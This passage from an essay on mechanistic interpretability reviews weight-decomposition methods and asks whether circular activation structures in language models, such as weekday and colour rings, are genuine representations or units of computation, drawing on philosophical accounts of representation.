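Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Of 38,912 available components, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available components, the number in use stayed roughly constant. By contrast, transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate a layer's computation, used nearly all of their available elements. The stable number of components in use supports the claim that the method doesn't keep dividing features more finely.

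The decomposition was less faithful than these figures suggest. With only the components marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. The researchers also found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. A 20-step search produced a divergence of 0.8 from the original output, and a 320-step search produced one of 40. The researchers don't think complete robustness is necessary or even desirable, but the argument about circles depends on enough of it.

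Each component reads only one direction, so a circle, which spans a plane, always appears as at least two components. The test for importance doesn't show whether those components belong together, so researchers have to decide. Bushnaq and colleagues built a method for grouping components but did not tune it carefully. They rarely used it because most single components were easy enough to interpret.

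Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied weight decomposition to larger models, one matrix at a time. They argue that weights alone leave too many possible decompositions, so they tie each weight component to a feature of the activations, and the two switch on and off together. In one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, a language model used as a judge picked out the odd example among five for 62 per cent of the components. It did so for only 20 per cent of the components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the rate expected from guessing.

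For circular concepts, this solution may bring back the original problem. Cao and colleagues learn the activation features with a sparse encoder that is much like an SAE and favours one element per day. They also omit the test that removes components in arbitrary combinations, because it had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Seven weight components for seven days would therefore be weak evidence that the layer treats the days separately.

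Neither group appears to have decomposed the weights behind a circular concept. The case studies by Bushnaq and colleagues cover pronouns, closing brackets, emoticons and several attention patterns. Those by Cao and colleagues cover changes of meaning and a standard task about who gave what to whom.

The closest results come from small networks trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components whose input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are their output directions. In the network's last weight matrix, the components came in pairs, and each pair handled the cosine and sine for one frequency, as one would expect if the plane spanned by the cosine and sine is a unit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports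 that each neuron in a different small network had a single frequency, and that its output phase was twice its input phase. The doubling makes sense because adding two angles also adds their phases.

These networks were trained on one task and had enough dimensions to represent their features separately. Singular value decomposition can't produce more components than the matrix has dimensions, so it would mix features together in a language model that stores many in superposition. A useful next step would be to decompose the MLP in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers have found 28 neurons that help to add months and numbers. If the decomposition is sound, it should recover the planes for the number circles without anyone specifying their periods.

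### When a structure represents something

Knowing which directions the weights read doesn't tell us what those directions represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for the thing in the network that carries information (the vehicle) and for what it represents (the content). A ring of activations is a vehicle, and hue is a possible content. A vehicle doesn't need to have the same shape as its content, just as a sentence can describe a circle without being round. A model could represent hue with eleven perpendicular directions, and a ring of activations might not represent anything.

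Many philosophers hold that the shape sometimes matters to what a system represents. On their account, one structure can represent another, as a map does, if the relations between its parts mirror the relations between the other's parts and the system uses this mirroring to do something successfully. The condition about use is essential because almost any structure mirrors almost any other, given enough freedom in matching their parts.

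Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this account to models trained on text and divides the condition about use into two questions. One is whether later processing is sensitive to the relations inside the structure. In an example Williams borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, the colours of a person's neurons happen to mirror some relation in the world, but they represent nothing because no process in the brain responds to them.

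To test whether a model uses the distances between colours, one could move its activation for "orange" towards "yellow", by so little that the model still treats it as orange, and then ask the model whether orange is more like red or yellow. If the answer shifts in proportion to the size of the move, the model is using the distances. Swapping one weekday's position for another's doesn't test whether the model uses the order of the days.

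Williams also asks whether the model succeeds because its geometry matches the world. Distances in a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. For language models, a more serious alternative is that the activations for colour words might mirror how people use those words, and match the colours themselves only because usage does.

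Williams proposes separating these explanations by changing the activations to match either the world or the word statistics more closely, and checking which change improves the model's performance. This requires cases where the two disagree. "Black" and "white" are a natural choice, since they often occur together although no two colours differ more in lightness. Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023, with cities instead of colours. Moving activations away from a city's true latitude and longitude made two models worse at naming its country. Williams notes that they didn't try the equivalent change for word statistics.

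What counts as success depends on how developers trained the model. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków tomorrow, "Warsaw" would be a wrong answer but would remain the most probable next word for a while. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw". A model trained further on people's ratings of its answers also has the task of being right, so there is more reason to expect it to contain structures that track the world.

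*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets out a related test with four conditions. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables reliable behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to be successful. Someone who consistently reads a map upside down will get lost, but still has a map. On this view, a model that systematically gives wrong answers about months could still represent them.

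For colour, Yetman relies on Patel and Pavlick's experiment with rotated colour codes. GPT-3's top three answers included the exact colour name in 34 per cent of cases with the true codes, 36 per cent with rotated codes and 13 per cent with random codes. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes the same experiment to suggest that the geometry of GPT-3's colour representations nearly matches that of RGB space, although the model's answers alone can't show this.

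### Three claims about a colour circle

People could draw at least three conclusions from a ring of hues in a model's activations: that the model represents hue as a circle, that it has learned perceptual structure, and that the circle is a unit of its computation. Successfully reducing the ring to simpler features affects these conclusions differently.

| The circle reduces to | "The model represents hue as a circle" | "It has learned perceptual structure" | "The circle is a unit of its computation" |
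|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | True if a later layer uses both coordinates together | Unaffected | False for any layer that reads one coordinate alone |
| Attributes | True if a later layer uses the order that the attributes create | True if shared attributes follow how colours look, and the model uses this | False for circuits that read single attributes |
| Separate states | False for hue in general, but possibly true of a cycle of named colours | Possibly true of named colours, but not of the shades between them | True at most of a cycle with a few positions |

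A reduction weakens the claim about perceptual structure least, because that claim concerns relations between colours, not the parts that produce them. Suppose a model represents orange as half "red" and half "yellow". It doesn't represent a hue angle, but it still captures the fact that orange lies between red and yellow. This claim is also the hardest to establish from the model's internals. Text-only models match human colour space weakly overall, and nobody has run Williams's comparison between colours and colour words.

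The claim could still be true if the model learned this structure from word statistics, just as a mapmaker who relies entirely on travellers' reports can still draw a map of the country. The claim depends on whether the model succeeds because the structure matches colours or only because it matches what people write about them.

Whether the model represents hue as a circle depends more on the kind of reduction. A reduction to two coordinates doesn't count against a circle, since every flat circle has two coordinates, unless later layers only ever use one at a time. If they used one coordinate only to tell whether a colour was warm and the other only to tell whether it was greenish, the activations would lie on a circle that the model didn't use. A reduction to separate states counts more strongly against a circle. If nothing between "green" and "blue" has a meaning of its own, the model represents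 a cyclic order of colour names. The steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B's colour ring doesn't exclude this possibility.

The claim that a circle is a unit of computation is the easiest to refute, but it needs to specify which computation, because the answer can differ between circuits. There is almost no direct evidence either way for hue. In Llama-3.1-8B, the part of the network that adds months uses number circles instead of the month circle, although the month circle may still help turn the sum back into a month.

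### Explaining a circle and explaining it away

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, one thing reduces to another if the second is more basic and the first depends on it or consists of it. Philosophers of science usually don't take a reduction to mean that the reduced thing was never real. Heat, for example, reduces to the kinetic energy of molecules but still causes burns.

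If the weekday circle consists of seven overlapping attributes, the days still lie in calendar order, and a later layer can still use that order. A researcher will need the attributes to predict the effect of moving Monday's representation halfway to Tuesday's, but may need only the circle to know which days the model is likely to confuse.

Showing that a structure isn't there takes different evidence. For the horseshoe from "tiny" to "huge", the evidence is that the data was built without a feature for extreme sizes. For a circle, it would be that the method produces an equally good circle from shuffled labels, or that the circle disappears on sentences left out of the fit.

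The Apollo essay's unused curve falls between these cases. It can be measured in the activations, but the network's computations don't use it. If the weekday circle turned out to be like this, the activations for weekdays would still lie on a circle, but the model would not represent the week as a circle. To show this, a researcher would have to rearrange the days within the plane, preserving whatever later layers use to tell them apart, and find that the model's answers don't change on any task where the order of the days matters.
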